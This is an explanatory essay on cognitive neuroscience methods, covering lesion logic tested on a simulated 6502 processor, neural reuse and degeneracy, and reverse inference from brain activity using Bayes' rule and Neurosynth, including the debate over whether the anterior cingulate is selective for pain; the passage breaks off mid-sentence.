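Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor family in the Apple I and the Atari game console, with 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches). The simulated processor ran three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which they treated as three behaviours of an animal.

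To imitate brain damage, they disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on. They then started each game and checked whether the system drew the first image. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and disabling any one of a further 186 stopped only one. Disabling any of the rest, about 45 per cent of the transistors, made no difference.

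A neuroscientist who did not know how a processor works might call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" because each is needed to start *Donkey Kong* but not the other two games. But these transistors form simple circuits, such as those that add numbers, which a processor can use in any program. They do not represent a game or do anything specific to one.

A general-purpose part can seem specialized for one video game when it fails. Consider a circuit that adds binary numbers column by column and carries a 1 when a column overflows. Suppose a faulty transistor makes the rightmost column always carry. The sum 3 + 1 still comes out as 4, because that column should carry anyway, but 2 + 1 comes out as 5 instead of 3. If *Donkey Kong* is the only game that needs a sum like 2 + 1 to start, it will be the only game that fails. Yet the transistor is no more specialized for *Donkey Kong* than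 for any other program that needs such a sum.

The label would also depend on which games Jonas and Kording tested. If they had added a fourth game, some of the 186 transistors would probably have stopped two games and no longer seemed specialized. They tested only whether a game started, so a transistor that made no difference might still matter later in the game. It would be accurate to say that forcing a "Donkey Kong transistor" on prevents *Donkey Kong*, but not *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*, from drawing its first image.

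Observing the transistors without disabling them led to similar mistakes. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the latest point on the screen. A few transistors switched on much more often at particular brightness levels, as some cells in the visual system do. But none of the five they show in detail was directly involved in setting the brightness. Jonas and Kording suggest that both the brightness and the switching probably changed between stages of the game.

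Brains differ from processors in ways that limit the comparison. Nerve cells are far more varied than transistors, and an animal rarely loses an ability when a single cell is lost. Neuroscientists usually study damage to whole regions, which may have clearer functions than single transistors. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling larger parts, such as the entire graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but they do not think that locating a function is the same as understanding how it works.

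Brains can also compensate for damage, which makes it easier to miss what a part contributes. Friston and Price describe patients who could still read after damage to either the left parietal cortex or a deeper pathway through the putamen and insula. A patient with damage to both could not read normally. Researchers who studied only patients with damage in one place could have concluded that neither pathway is involved in reading.

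Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from their experiment if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, such as one calculation, while they disabled its parts. They also say a better theory would have helped, because researchers who knew that processors contain adding circuits could have looked for them. In a table of demands for the processor, the columns would then stand for operations such as adding and storing numbers, and each row would be a game that combines them.

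## How many tasks a brain region serves

A region of the brain may take part in many mental abilities, just as an adding circuit in a processor serves every program that adds numbers. In 2000 Laurent Cohen and colleagues found that part of the left fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, was more active when people looked at words than when they looked at checkerboards. They concluded that it identifies the visual forms of words, and many researchers still call it the visual word form area.

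Cathy Price and Karl Friston objected in 2005 that the region also responds in comparisons that have little to do with written words. *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* (Klein, 2012) lists some of their examples. The region is more active when people name pictures than when they read the names of objects. It also responds when people name patches of colour and read Braille words by touch.

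Price and Friston thought the problem was the vocabulary used to describe the region. "Identifying word forms" describes one use of it, and they wanted a label that covered every task in which it is active. They proposed "sensorimotor integration", which means combining information from the senses with information about movement. Klein illustrates the idea with the fast Fourier transform, software that splits a signal into its frequencies. An image program may use this operation to find detail it can discard, and an audio program may use the same operation to separate channels.

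Klein accepts that the label is true of the fusiform region but thinks it explains very little. Nearly all the cortex combines sensory and motor information in some sense, so the label cannot explain why reading engages this region rather than another. It is also hard to imagine a theory of reading that the label would contradict. Klein does not expect further research always to find a better general label. In many diesel trucks, for example, the pistons normally use burning fuel to drive the wheels. When the driver turns on the engine brake, the wheels drive the pistons instead, which compress air and slow the truck. Klein thinks that any description covering both uses, such as "controls the truck's speed", would be true of everything under the hood.

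Klein's example is less decisive than he suggests. He has shown that a general label can be uninformative, but not that it has to be. A piston always passes force between the gas in a cylinder and the crankshaft, and that description is general yet true of few other parts.

### Counting task domains

The fusiform region could be unusual. To find out how common such breadth is, Anderson (*Neural reuse*, 2010) sorted 1,469 published fMRI experiments into eleven domains, including vision, language, emotion, mathematics and reasoning. He divided the cortex into 998 small regions, assigned each reported activation to the region with the nearest centre, and counted the domains in which each region was active.

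Of the 968 regions that were active in at least one experiment, 92 per cent were active in two or more of the eleven domains, and the average region was active in 4.3. When Anderson used 66 larger regions instead, the average rose to 9.1.

Anderson explains these numbers by neural reuse, the theory that circuits often acquire new uses through evolution and learning while keeping their old ones. He distinguishes a circuit's "working", the operation it performs, from its "uses", the abilities that operation contributes to. For example, Roux and colleagues electrically stimulated a site in the left angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, and disrupted both calculation and people's awareness of their own fingers. Anderson suggests that a circuit that first served finger awareness now also helps people handle numbers.

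In *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2013) tried to work out the function of another region, in the left precentral gyrus, that is active in both finger and number tasks. They searched a database of 2,603 studies and found 80 tasks that activated it, 60 of them in domains such as attention, language and memory. Many of these tasks had people generate items, hold back a response or keep things in order. They looked for something that all these tasks could use and suggested, among other things, storing items in order. This label is more informative than "sensorimotor integration", but they chose it after seeing the tasks. A stronger test would be to predict which new tasks activate the region.

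Neural reuse also predicts that abilities that evolved late should depend on widely scattered regions, because useful circuits would by then have existed in many places. Of the eight domains Anderson compared, language activated the most scattered regions and attention the least scattered. He also predicted that older regions would serve more domains. Researchers do not agree on which regions are older, so he assumed that regions further back in the brain are older. The correlation was in the expected direction but accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. *Reuse in the brain and elsewhere* (2010), a published reply, accepts that reuse occurs but attributes it to causes that differ between domains and happen to have similar results. Anderson's counts are also compatible with that view.

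A more basic weakness of the counts is that a region counts as serving a domain if even one experiment in that domain activates it. If 95 of a region's 100 activations came from language tasks and one came from each of five other domains, the region would count as serving six domains, although it is nearly specialized for language.

Anderson and Pessoa (2011), in *Quantifying the diversity of neural activations in individual brain regions*, used a measure that avoids this problem. If *p* is the share of a region's activations that comes from each domain, their formula for eleven domains is equivalent to

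diversity = 1 − √((11 × sum of *p*² − 1) / 10).

Diversity is 0 when all of a region's activations come from one domain and 1 when they come equally from all eleven. The nearly specialized region in the example would score 0.05. In a set of 1,138 experiments, average diversity was 0.70 for 78 large regions and 0.52 for 595 small ones. In one small region with a diversity of 0.52, 42 per cent of the activations came from experiments on imagining actions, 27 per cent from performing them, 20 per cent from reasoning and 11 per cent from working memory.

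Most regions are therefore broad by this measure too, though small regions are less so. The small regions were active in an average of only about eleven experiments, and regions with more experiments tended to score higher, so more data could change the scores. Both analyses also use results from subtractions, so a region that responds only to difficulty will count as serving mathematics if the mathematics tasks are harder than their comparison tasks.

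### Regions and their partners

If different abilities use many of the same regions, something else must distinguish them. Anderson thinks it is how the regions work together. To test this, he and Penner-Wilger drew a network for each of ten domains, linking two regions if they were active together more often than chance would predict. They compared every pair of networks with the formula

overlap = 2 × number shared / (number in first network + number in second network).

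If one domain used 50 regions, another used 40, and they had 27 in common, the overlap would be (2 × 27) / (50 + 40) = 0.6. In the real data, the average overlap was 0.60 for regions but only 0.09 for links. Two networks are unlikely to share many links by chance because there are far more possible links than regions, so most of this gap is not evidence for reuse. Random networks of the same size had overlaps of 0.50 for regions and 0.14 for links. The brain networks differed from these values reliably but only slightly, in the direction Anderson predicted.

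Drawing on the fusiform region, Klein similarly recommends assigning a function to a region only within a particular network. The fusiform region might identify word forms when it works with language regions and do something else when it works with regions that process touch. In line with this proposal, *Reading Reshapes Stimulus Selectivity in the Visual Word Form Area* (2024) reports that the region's response to words, compared with unfamiliar characters, depended on whether people were trying to read.

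Researchers usually know which task people are doing but not which network is active, so they infer the network from the task. Klein warns that they may have sorted the tasks wrongly. For instance, he argues that moral decisions consistently activate a set of regions that people also use when they imagine being in someone else's position. If so, differences in brain activity between two moral dilemmas may reflect different demands on this one network rather than separate pathways for different kinds of moral thinking.

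Replacing regions with networks does not produce a one-to-one mapping either. In *Understanding brain networks and brain organization*, Pessoa (2014) expects this change to reduce the problem, but points out that the brain can reasonably be divided into networks in several ways, each of which reveals something different.

### Different regions for the same ability

Structurally different parts of the brain can also perform the same function, a property called degeneracy. Pessoa distinguishes it from redundancy, in which the parts are identical, like a generator and its backup. The patients who could still read after damage to either of two pathways, but not after damage to both, are an example of degeneracy within one brain. The parts that perform a function can also differ between people. Most people depend mainly on the left hemisphere for language, but some depend mainly on the right,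 which is more common among left-handers.

When different sets of brain regions can support the same ability, which is called degeneracy, a region can contribute to that ability without being necessary for it. Researchers who find the region inactive or damaged therefore cannot conclude that the person lacks the ability.

*Laboratory-based and autobiographical retrieval tasks differ substantially in their neural substrates* (McDermott, Szpunar and Christ, 2009) compared two common ways of studying how people remember events. In laboratory studies, people usually learn a list of words or pictures and later judge whether each item is old or new. In autobiographical studies, they typically see a cue word and recall an event from their own lives. The researchers combined earlier imaging results into one brain map for each method and found that the maps overlapped in very few areas.

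The two kinds of study also differed in their materials and timing, which could have produced different maps. *Are There Multiple Kinds of Episodic Memory?* (Chen, Gilmore and colleagues, 2017) removed most of these differences. In it, 27 people studied 126 pictures of scenes and then took two tests in the scanner. In one test they reported whether they remembered studying a scene, and in the other whether it reminded them of a specific event in their lives. The researchers compared "yes" answers to studied scenes across the two tests, so the kind of picture, its history in the experiment and the button press were the same.

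Brain activity still differed. Life memories produced more activity in the default mode network, a set of regions also active when people rest or think about themselves. Memories of studied pictures produced more activity in a parietal network associated with recognition and in parts of a network associated with control.

Chen and colleagues conclude that episodic memory is not a single construct. If they are right, the two sets of regions support different abilities, so this is not a case of degeneracy, in which different regions support the same function. Someone who thinks both tests measure one ability could use the same data as evidence for degeneracy. Researchers cannot tell from the scans alone whether the tests measure the same ability.

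Chen and colleagues used a subtraction, so their comparison could not show what the two kinds of remembering share. In *A common functional brain network for autobiographical, episodic, and semantic memory retrieval*, Burianova, McIntosh and Grady used the same pictures to prompt personal memories, recent memories and general knowledge, and looked for regions active in all three. As the title indicates, they found a common network, so two kinds of remembering can share many regions and still differ in others.

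### Faces, language and difficult tasks

Some regions seem much more specialized than Anderson's counts suggest. The best known is the fusiform face area, a face-responsive region that Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues described in 1997. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues later reported that it also responds to birds and cars in people who are experts on them, and proposed that it distinguishes members of any familiar category. But a weaker response to cars does not show that the region is as involved in recognizing cars as it is in recognizing faces. When Josef Parvizi and colleagues electrically stimulated this part of the brain in a patient in 2012, the patient reported that faces looked distorted while other objects changed much less.

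Klein points out that researchers can agree on the measurements and still disagree about selectivity. Kanwisher's group took the stronger response to faces than to houses as evidence of a separate process for faces. Alumit Ishai and colleagues found a similar difference but treated recognizing faces and houses as two cases of one process spread over a wider area.

Differences between people's brains complicate the evidence on language. Researchers have long associated Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, with language, but they have also found activity there when people plan movements, imitate actions and listen to music. Many of these findings come from studies that align people's brains to a standard template and average their activity. Averaging can make two tasks appear to use the same area even if they use separate areas in each person.

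Suppose three people each have two neighboring brain spots, one that responds only to sentences and one that responds only to difficult sums. Each spot responds with 3 units to its own task and 0 to the other. The positions of the spots differ slightly from person to person.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Sentences | Sums | | |
| Ben | | Sentences | Sums | |
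| Carla | | | Sentences | Sums |
| Average response to sentences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average response to sums | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the three people's responses are averaged, positions 2 and 3 respond equally to sentences and sums, although no position does so in any one person. Scanning more people whose brains vary in the same way would make this false overlap look more certain.

Researchers can avoid the problem by first locating the spots in each person. Evelina Fedorenko, John Duncan and Kanwisher did this for Broca's area in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area* (2012). Participants read sentences and lists of made-up words, and after each one judged whether a particular word had appeared in it. The researchers looked for voxels that responded more to sentences, which should include those that process language, and voxels that responded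 more to the made-up words, which were harder to remember. They then measured both sets in separate tasks, including arithmetic, working memory and cognitive control.

The language voxels responded little or not at all to the other tasks, while the neighbouring voxels responded to a wide range of them. In 2020 Fedorenko and Idan Blank argued that "Broca's area" therefore does not name one functional unit, and that researchers should stop asking what it does as a whole. *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* reports similar results for language regions elsewhere. Only one of these, in the left middle frontal gyrus, responded to arithmetic, working memory or tasks such as the Stroop.

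Locating regions separately in each person does not guarantee this result, because the researchers test those regions on tasks they did not use to choose the voxels. But the method excludes voxels that respond equally to sentences and made-up words from both sets, so the two sets may not cover all of Broca's area.

*The Extended Language Network* (2026) confirms the effect of averaging in a much larger sample. Language areas looked less selective when the researchers used the same voxels for all 772 participants than when they located the areas in each person. Fixed voxels can miss a person's language area and include part of a neighbouring area that responds to demanding tasks. The study also found 17 further areas that respond to language, ten of them below the cortex or in the cerebellum. Even a selective language system therefore includes many areas, and researchers do not yet know what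 the additional ones contribute.

The neighbouring areas belong to what Duncan calls the multiple-demand network, a set of mainly frontal and parietal areas that become more active during many kinds of difficult tasks. Duncan suggests that they help people divide a complicated task into steps and concentrate on what each step requires. Averaging across people might have made these areas seem to serve more tasks than they do too, so in 2013 Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher examined them in individuals. The same voxels responded to difficult arithmetic, holding information in working memory and ignoring distractions, so averaging alone does not explain why these areas seem to serve so many tasks.

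### Different patterns in one region

Two experiences can activate the same region in the same person and still produce different patterns of activity there. Suppose pain raises activity in four voxels by 3, 1, 3 and 1 units, and social rejection raises it by 1, 3, 1 and 3. The average rise is 2 units for both, so comparing the averages would show no difference. But adding the rises in the first and third voxels and subtracting those in the other two gives 4 for pain and −4 for rejection.

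*Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain* (2011) reports that areas involved in the physical sensation of pain became active when people looked at a photograph of a former partner who had recently left them. In *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection* (2014), Woo, Koban and colleagues studied the same question in 60 participants, including 40 from the earlier research. Participants felt painful heat or harmless warmth on the arm in some trials, and looked at a photograph of their former partner or a friend in others. They rated the painful heat and the former partner's photograph as about equally unpleasant.

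The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns how much weight to give each voxel to tell conditions apart. They trained it on all participants but one, tested it on the remaining person, and repeated this for everyone. The pain pattern distinguished painful heat from warmth with 92 per cent accuracy, but photographs of former partners from those of friends with only 59 per cent, which was not reliably better than guessing. The rejection pattern was 80 per cent accurate for the photographs and 59 per cent for heat.

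The training partly explains this result. To find the pain pattern, the researchers contrasted painful heat with all the other conditions, including rejection, which favoured a pattern that left out anything pain and rejection share. But they also trained separate classifiers on small areas of the brain, some to distinguish painful heat from warmth and others to distinguish former partners from friends. In part of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, the pain classifier was 85 per cent accurate and the rejection classifier 71 per cent. When the researchers used the pain pattern to classify rejection, and the rejection pattern to classify pain, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent.

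Woo and colleagues concluded that pain and rejection have separate representations in this region, although some of them had concluded the opposite from the earlier data. They found similar patterns for the two experiences elsewhere, including in the right temporoparietal junction, which people use when thinking about others. A weak shared signal also remains possible, since the uncertainty range for the 59 per cent results was 47 to 72 per cent.

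If two experiences produce reliably different patterns of blood flow, the groups of active cells must differ to some extent. Similar patterns are weaker evidence that the same cells are active, because each voxel combines signals from so many cells that different ones could produce similar patterns.

A similar dispute concerns feeling pain and seeing someone else in pain. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) describes two challenges to the older view that the brain represents both in the same way. The shared activity might reflect something more general, such as arousal, or it might hide separate patterns. In *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain* (2024), Li, Racey and colleagues found that a pattern developed to detect physical pain could also distinguish responses to images of pain from those to other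 images. They consider the question unresolved.

### Single cells

Some groups of cells are highly selective. In 2006 Doris Tsao and colleagues used fMRI to find a face area in monkeys and then recorded from single cells there. Of the cells that responded to pictures, 97 per cent responded selectively to faces.

Cells in the prefrontal cortex often respond to combinations of conditions, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two objects in order and then either recognize or reproduce the sequence. Many cells responded to combinations, for instance to a particular object only at one position in the sequence and in one version of the task. Calling such a cell an "object cell" or a "task cell" would be misleading, because its response to the object depends on the task.

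Mixed responses can be useful. Suppose an animal should act on object A only in task 1 and on object B only in task 2. A cell that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold cannot follow this rule if each input signals only the object or only the task. It can if one input responds only to A in task 1 and another responds only to B in task 2.

In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory published recordings from more than 600,000 cells in mice that turned a wheel to report where they saw an image. Even in this simple task, activity related to the coming movement appeared in almost every part of the brain, while activity related to the image was more restricted and appeared first in visual areas.

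### Where breadth is greatest

Anderson and Pessoa's scores also vary across the brain, as these examples show.

| Region | Common association | Diversity, left | Diversity, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transverse temporal cortex | Early processing of sound | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Amygdala (below the cortex) | Emotion | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Pericalcarine cortex | Early processing of sight | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Fusiform gyrus | Recognizing objects, words and faces | 0.78 | 0.81 |
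| Inferior parietal cortex | Attention and number | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Superior frontal cortex | Control of thought and action | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Auditory cortex is among the most specialized. The only two small regions with a diversity of zero are in cortex that handles movement and touch, and both were active only when people performed actions. The right inferior parietal cortex and the left superior frontal cortex have the two highest scores, which fits the breadth of the multiple-demand network. But the superior parietal cortex scores only 0.70 on both sides, the average for large regions, and the left lateral occipital cortex, which processes sight, scores higher, at 0.85.

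The fusiform gyrus scores about 0.8 even though it contains the face area, because a whole gyrus can include several specialized patches. The score is good evidence that the gyrus serves many tasks, but not that each part of it does. In the multiple-demand network, by contrast, single voxels respond to many tasks in individual people, and the recordings from monkeys suggest that many prefrontal cells have mixed responses.

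## Inferring a mental process from brain activity

If most brain regions take part in many tasks, activity in one of them is uncertain evidence of what a person is thinking or feeling, but people often rely on it. In November 2007 the *New York Times* printed an article by researchers who had scanned undecided voters while they looked at presidential candidates. The article reported that photographs of Mitt Romney produced activity in the amygdala, "a brain area linked to anxiety", and that photographs of Fred Thompson produced activity in two areas that the researchers linked to empathy. Poldrack later quoted both claims as a sign of how strongly people want to read minds with scanners. The amygdala also responds to pleasant, surprising and unfamiliar things, so its activity alone could not show that Romney made anyone anxious.

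### An argument in three steps

The writers relied on reverse inference, from the voters' brain activity to their feelings. In 2006 Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, wrote the argument out in this form:

1. In this study, region Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, region Z was active when people supposedly used process X.
3. Therefore people used process X during task A.

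Activity in region Z doesn't prove that someone is using process X, even if Z is active every time people use X. Streets get wet whenever it rains, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed a car. Logicians call this kind of faulty inference affirming the consequent. Inferring X from activity in Z would be valid if Z were active only when people used X.

Poldrack gives two examples that involve the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds to rewards. In a PET study, people played an exchange game and could punish players who cheated them. The striatum was active when they punished a cheat effectively, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another study, mother rats had more activity in the striatum when their pups suckled than when the mothers received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling is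 more rewarding.

Poldrack wants scientists to keep inferring mental processes from brain activity, because these inferences can suggest hypotheses worth testing. He recommends that they ask how much the activity should change their confidence that people used a particular process.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule answers that question. Write *X* for "people used the process" and *Z* for "the region was active", and read P(*X* | *Z*) as the probability of *X* given *Z*. Then

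P(*X* | *Z*) = P(*Z* | *X*) × P(*X*) / [P(*Z* | *X*) × P(*X*) + P(*Z* | not *X*) × P(not *X*)].

P(*X*) is the prior, the probability that people used the process before anyone looks at the scan. It depends on the task, so the prior for language is high when people read a story and lower when they watch moving dots. P(*Z* | *X*) is how often the region is active when people use the process. Researchers estimate it from experiments that engage the process on purpose, which is forward inference. P(*Z* | not *X*) is how often the region is active when people do not use the process. Estimating it requires many other tasks, so a single experiment provides little information about it. The result, P(*X* | *Z*), is the posterior, the probability that people used the process given that the region was active.

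The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the scan = odds before the scan × P(*Z* | *X*) / P(*Z* | not *X*).

The last fraction is the Bayes factor. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong.

### Language and Broca's area

Poldrack applied the rule to the claim that activity in Broca's area shows that people are using language. He used BrainMap, a database in which each experimental comparison has a label for the kind of mental activity it concerns. At the time, it held 3,222 comparisons from 749 papers. He counted how many of the comparisons reported activity inside a cube 20 millimetres wide in the left inferior frontal gyrus, where Broca's area lies.

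| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 | 365 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 | 2,857 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 | 3,222 |

The region was active in 166 / 869 = 0.191 of the language comparisons and 199 / 2,353 = 0.085 of the others. The Bayes factor is therefore about 2.3. Someone who thought it equally likely that people were or were not using language should raise the probability from 0.5 to

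0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085) = 0.69.

A lower prior gives a lower posterior. Language comparisons made up 27 per cent of the database. If that share is the prior, the posterior is 166 / 365, or about 0.45, so language would still be less likely than not. Neither prior suits every experiment, because 0.5 is a convention and 27 per cent reflects what scientists had chosen to study.

Finding no activity is even weaker evidence. The region was inactive in 81 per cent of the language comparisons and 92 per cent of the others, so its inactivity lowers the probability that a comparison involved language only from a prior of 0.5 to 0.47.

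These figures depend on BrainMap's labels. People may silently name pictures or repeat instructions during comparisons not labelled "language", in which case the region may be more selective for language than the calculation suggests. Poldrack also found that the Bayes factor fell from 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide to 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. This fits the later finding that language areas lie beside areas that respond to many difficult tasks, since a large cube will include both. But a small cube contains fewer reported activations, so its Bayes factor is less certain.

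### Regions that are active in most tasks

A region can respond nearly every time people use a process and still be useless for detecting that process. The table compares Poldrack's result with two invented regions.

| Region | Active with the process | Active without it | Bayes factor | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 | Posterior from a prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active in most tasks | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
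| Broca's area (20 mm cube) | 0.191 | 0.085 | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Rarely active but selective | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.53 |

The first region is active in 80 per cent of experiments that engage the process, but its activity has almost no effect on the probability that the process is engaged. The third region is active in only 20 per cent of those experiments, yet its activity is strong evidence for the process. Even so, with a prior of 0.1, that evidence raises the probability to only slightly above one half. Researchers often start with a low prior because they tend to use reverse inference to explain unexpected activity, and so suggest a process that the task was not designed to engage.

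Some regions are active in a large share of experiments. In *NeuroVault.org*, Gorgolewski, Varoquaux and colleagues (2015) combined 678 brain maps that researchers had shared online and counted how often each voxel passed a fixed threshold. The front of the insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex were among the most frequently active regions. Activity there is therefore probably poor evidence for any one process, unless that process produces it much more often than other processes do.

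### Neurosynth

Researchers need results from many experiments to estimate how often a region is active. In *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (2011), Tal Yarkoni and colleagues introduced Neurosynth, a system that collects these results automatically. It held more than 10,000 studies by 2015.

According to Neurosynth's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a program reads the web version of each article and collects anything in a table that looks like a set of brain coordinates. It also tags the article with the words and phrases that appear in it often. The developers keep terms that seem to have psychological or anatomical content, such as "emotion", and discard terms such as "necessary". For each remaining term, the program compares the coordinates from articles that use the term often with those from articles that do not. For example, the entry for *Organization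 of felt and seen pain responses in anterior cingulate cortex* (Morrison and Downing, 2007) has 35 sets of coordinates and a weight of 0.631 for "pain".

The website shows two maps for each term. The first shows where articles that use the term consistently report activity, and the second shows where activity is associated with use of the term. Suppose a voxel is active in 30 per cent of articles that use "emotion", while activity spread evenly over the brain would give 5 per cent. The voxel will appear on the first map. But if it is also active in 30 per cent of the other articles, it will not appear on the second.

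The developers originally called these the forward inference and reverse inference maps. They later renamed the maps and called the old names a mistake, because the maps show the results of statistical tests, not probabilities from Bayes' rule. A high value on the second map is strong evidence of some association, but that association may be weak, and the process may still be improbable when the region is active.

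Chang, Yarkoni and colleagues (2012), in *Decoding the Role of the Insula in Human Cognition*, used Neurosynth to study the insula, which is active so often that its functions had been hard to determine. They divided it into three parts according to how activity in each part rises and falls with activity elsewhere in the brain while people rest, then looked up the terms associated with each part. The upper front part was active across the widest range of studies and was associated with demanding mental work such as switching between tasks. The lower front part was associated with emotion, and the back part with sensation and pain.

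Dividing the insula into zones makes some inferences more precise, but activity in its upper front part remains ambiguous. Kwon (2026) combined 36 contrasts from 540 people and found that this part responded to pain, other unpleasant things, pleasant things and tasks that require cognitive control. Other zones responded to only one of these. Activity reported only as being "in the insula" therefore has many possible explanations. In 2011, however, the marketing writer Martin Lindstrom used insula activity in unpublished scans to argue, again in the *New York Times*, that people love their iPhones.

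### From a word in an article to a process in a person

Neurosynth counts words in articles, which does not directly measure participants' mental processes. It gives Morrison and Downing's study a single weight for "pain", although the study concerns both feeling pain and seeing someone else in pain. *Neurosynth Compose* (Kent, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that the term may be equally frequent in studies of physical pain and of social or emotional pain. The original program also pools all the coordinates in an article, even if they come from different contrasts, so a comparison of painful heat with warmth and a comparison of patients with healthy people would both count as results about pain. It also cannot distinguish increases in activity from decreases.

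Other errors come from how scientists write. *NeuroQuery, comprehensive meta-analysis of human brain mapping* compares several vocabularies and concludes that neuroscience has no established one, so articles on the same process may use different terms. Researchers who expect the amygdala to be involved in emotion are more likely to look for activity there and report it. And if an article calls the n-back a "working memory task", the program counts the article as evidence about working memory, whether or not the n-back measures that ability.

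Neurosynth's developers know about these problems but still think words are a reasonable substitute for broad categories such as language or emotion, because the maps they produce resemble those from studies that people selected and labelled by hand. They are less confident about narrower constructs such as disgust, which is hard to separate from negative emotion in general. Kent and colleagues now offer a version of the system that lets researchers choose individual contrasts. This removes the errors from pooling, but researchers still have to decide which process each contrast engages.

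### The anterior cingulate and pain

The main dispute over Neurosynth concerns the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. Researchers have linked this region to pain, emotion, conflict between responses, cognitive control and the detection of salient events, meaning those that stand out as important. Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, argued that these earlier claims rested on forward inference and that reverse inference would show which was right.

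They chose eight points along the region and compared four terms, "pain" (410 studies), "executive" (531), "conflict" (246) and "salience" (222). For each term and point, they took the Z-score, which measures the strength of the evidence for any association between activity at that point and the term. "Pain" passed their threshold at seven of the eight points, "conflict" at one, and the other two terms at none. Among all the psychological terms in the database, "pain" had the highest Z-score at six of the points. They concluded that pain was the best description of what the region does.

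Lieberman and Eisenberger suggested that earlier researchers had been misled partly because many articles use the name "dorsal anterior cingulate" for activity in the area just above it. In *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015), Yarkoni accepted that he had once made this mistake, but pointed out that they had made it too, in their influential study of social exclusion. That study reported activity in the "dorsal anterior cingulate" at a point where Neurosynth shows no significant association with pain.

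Yarkoni agreed that parts of the region are active more often in studies of pain than in most others, but he objected to the word "selective". He argued that comparing pain with only three groups of alternatives cannot show that the region responds only to pain. Other researchers have linked the region to fear, learning what things are worth, and control of the heartbeat and other bodily functions. When Yarkoni made maps for further terms, many showed activity in the region. He also compared pain directly with some of the alternatives, using only studies that mentioned one of the two terms. Pain produced activity more often than emotion or touch did, but not reliably more often than fear, salience or bodily control. These comparisons used only a few hundred studies, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

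He also objected to ranking terms by Z-score, because a Z-score rises with the number of studies. Suppose that a point is active in 10 per cent of studies overall, in 20 per cent of 400 pain studies and in 25 per cent of 40 fear studies. Fear has the stronger association with activity, but the Z-score is about 0.10 / √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 6.7 for pain and 0.15 / √(0.1 × 0.9 / 40) = 3.2 for fear. Lieberman and Eisenberger had used Z-scores because posteriors can be misleadingly high when there are few studies. Ranking by Z-score avoids that real problem but favours the topics researchers have studied most.

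When Yarkoni instead ranked terms by posterior probability, another term came ahead of "pain" at most points in the region. At one point, the leading terms were "experiencing" (86 per cent), "pain" (82 per cent) and "empathic" (81 per cent). As "experiencing" illustrates, such terms correspond only loosely to mental processes.

Even a fair ranking could be misleading, because experimenters can easily cause strong pain but usually have only pictures to cause fear or disgust. A region equally involved in pain and emotion would then seem more involved in pain.

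Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2016) replied to Lieberman and Eisenberger in *Pain in the ACC?*. They took one of the seven points where pain had passed the threshold, found 647 studies with activity nearby, and read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 to classify them by topic. Only 12 per cent were about physical pain, while half were about cognition. They added that, in single-cell recordings, only a small minority of cells in the region respond to pain.

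Most of the gap between a posterior of 82 per cent and one of 12 per cent comes from the prior. Neurosynth sets the prior for every term at 0.5 to avoid favouring common terms over rare ones. A posterior of 0.82 then implies a Bayes factor of 0.82 / 0.18, or about 4.6. But "pain" was a term in only 410 of the 10,903 studies, or 3.8 per cent. With that share as the prior, the same Bayes factor gives a posterior of about 15 per cent. This only roughly matches the published 12 per cent, because the two published figures come from different points and different ways of classifying studies.

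In *Reply to Wager et al*, Torre, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) defended equal priors, which they called "fair priors". Equal priors are reasonable for asking which term the activity supports most, because a topic's popularity should not affect the answer. They are unsuitable for estimating the probability that people in a given study were in pain, and Lieberman and Eisenberger themselves warned that 0.82 does not mean an 82 per cent chance. The 12 per cent figure does not show that the link with pain is weak, because pain studies are a small part of the literature.

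But a region is selective only if it responds to one process and not to others, and no choice of prior can establish that. The hand count and the single-cell recordings are good evidence that this region is not selective for pain. Lieberman and Eisenberger also proposed that it responds to threats to survival in general, including hunger, breathlessness and social rejection. Yarkoni noted, as did Wager and colleagues, that a region that responds to all of these is not selective for pain.

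### Comparing two stated hypotheses

The philosopher Edouard Machery defended reverse inference in 2014 by changing the question. He argued that researchers should compare two definite hypotheses and ask which makes the observed activity more probable. Activity in region *Z* favours hypothesis 1 over hypothesis 2 if

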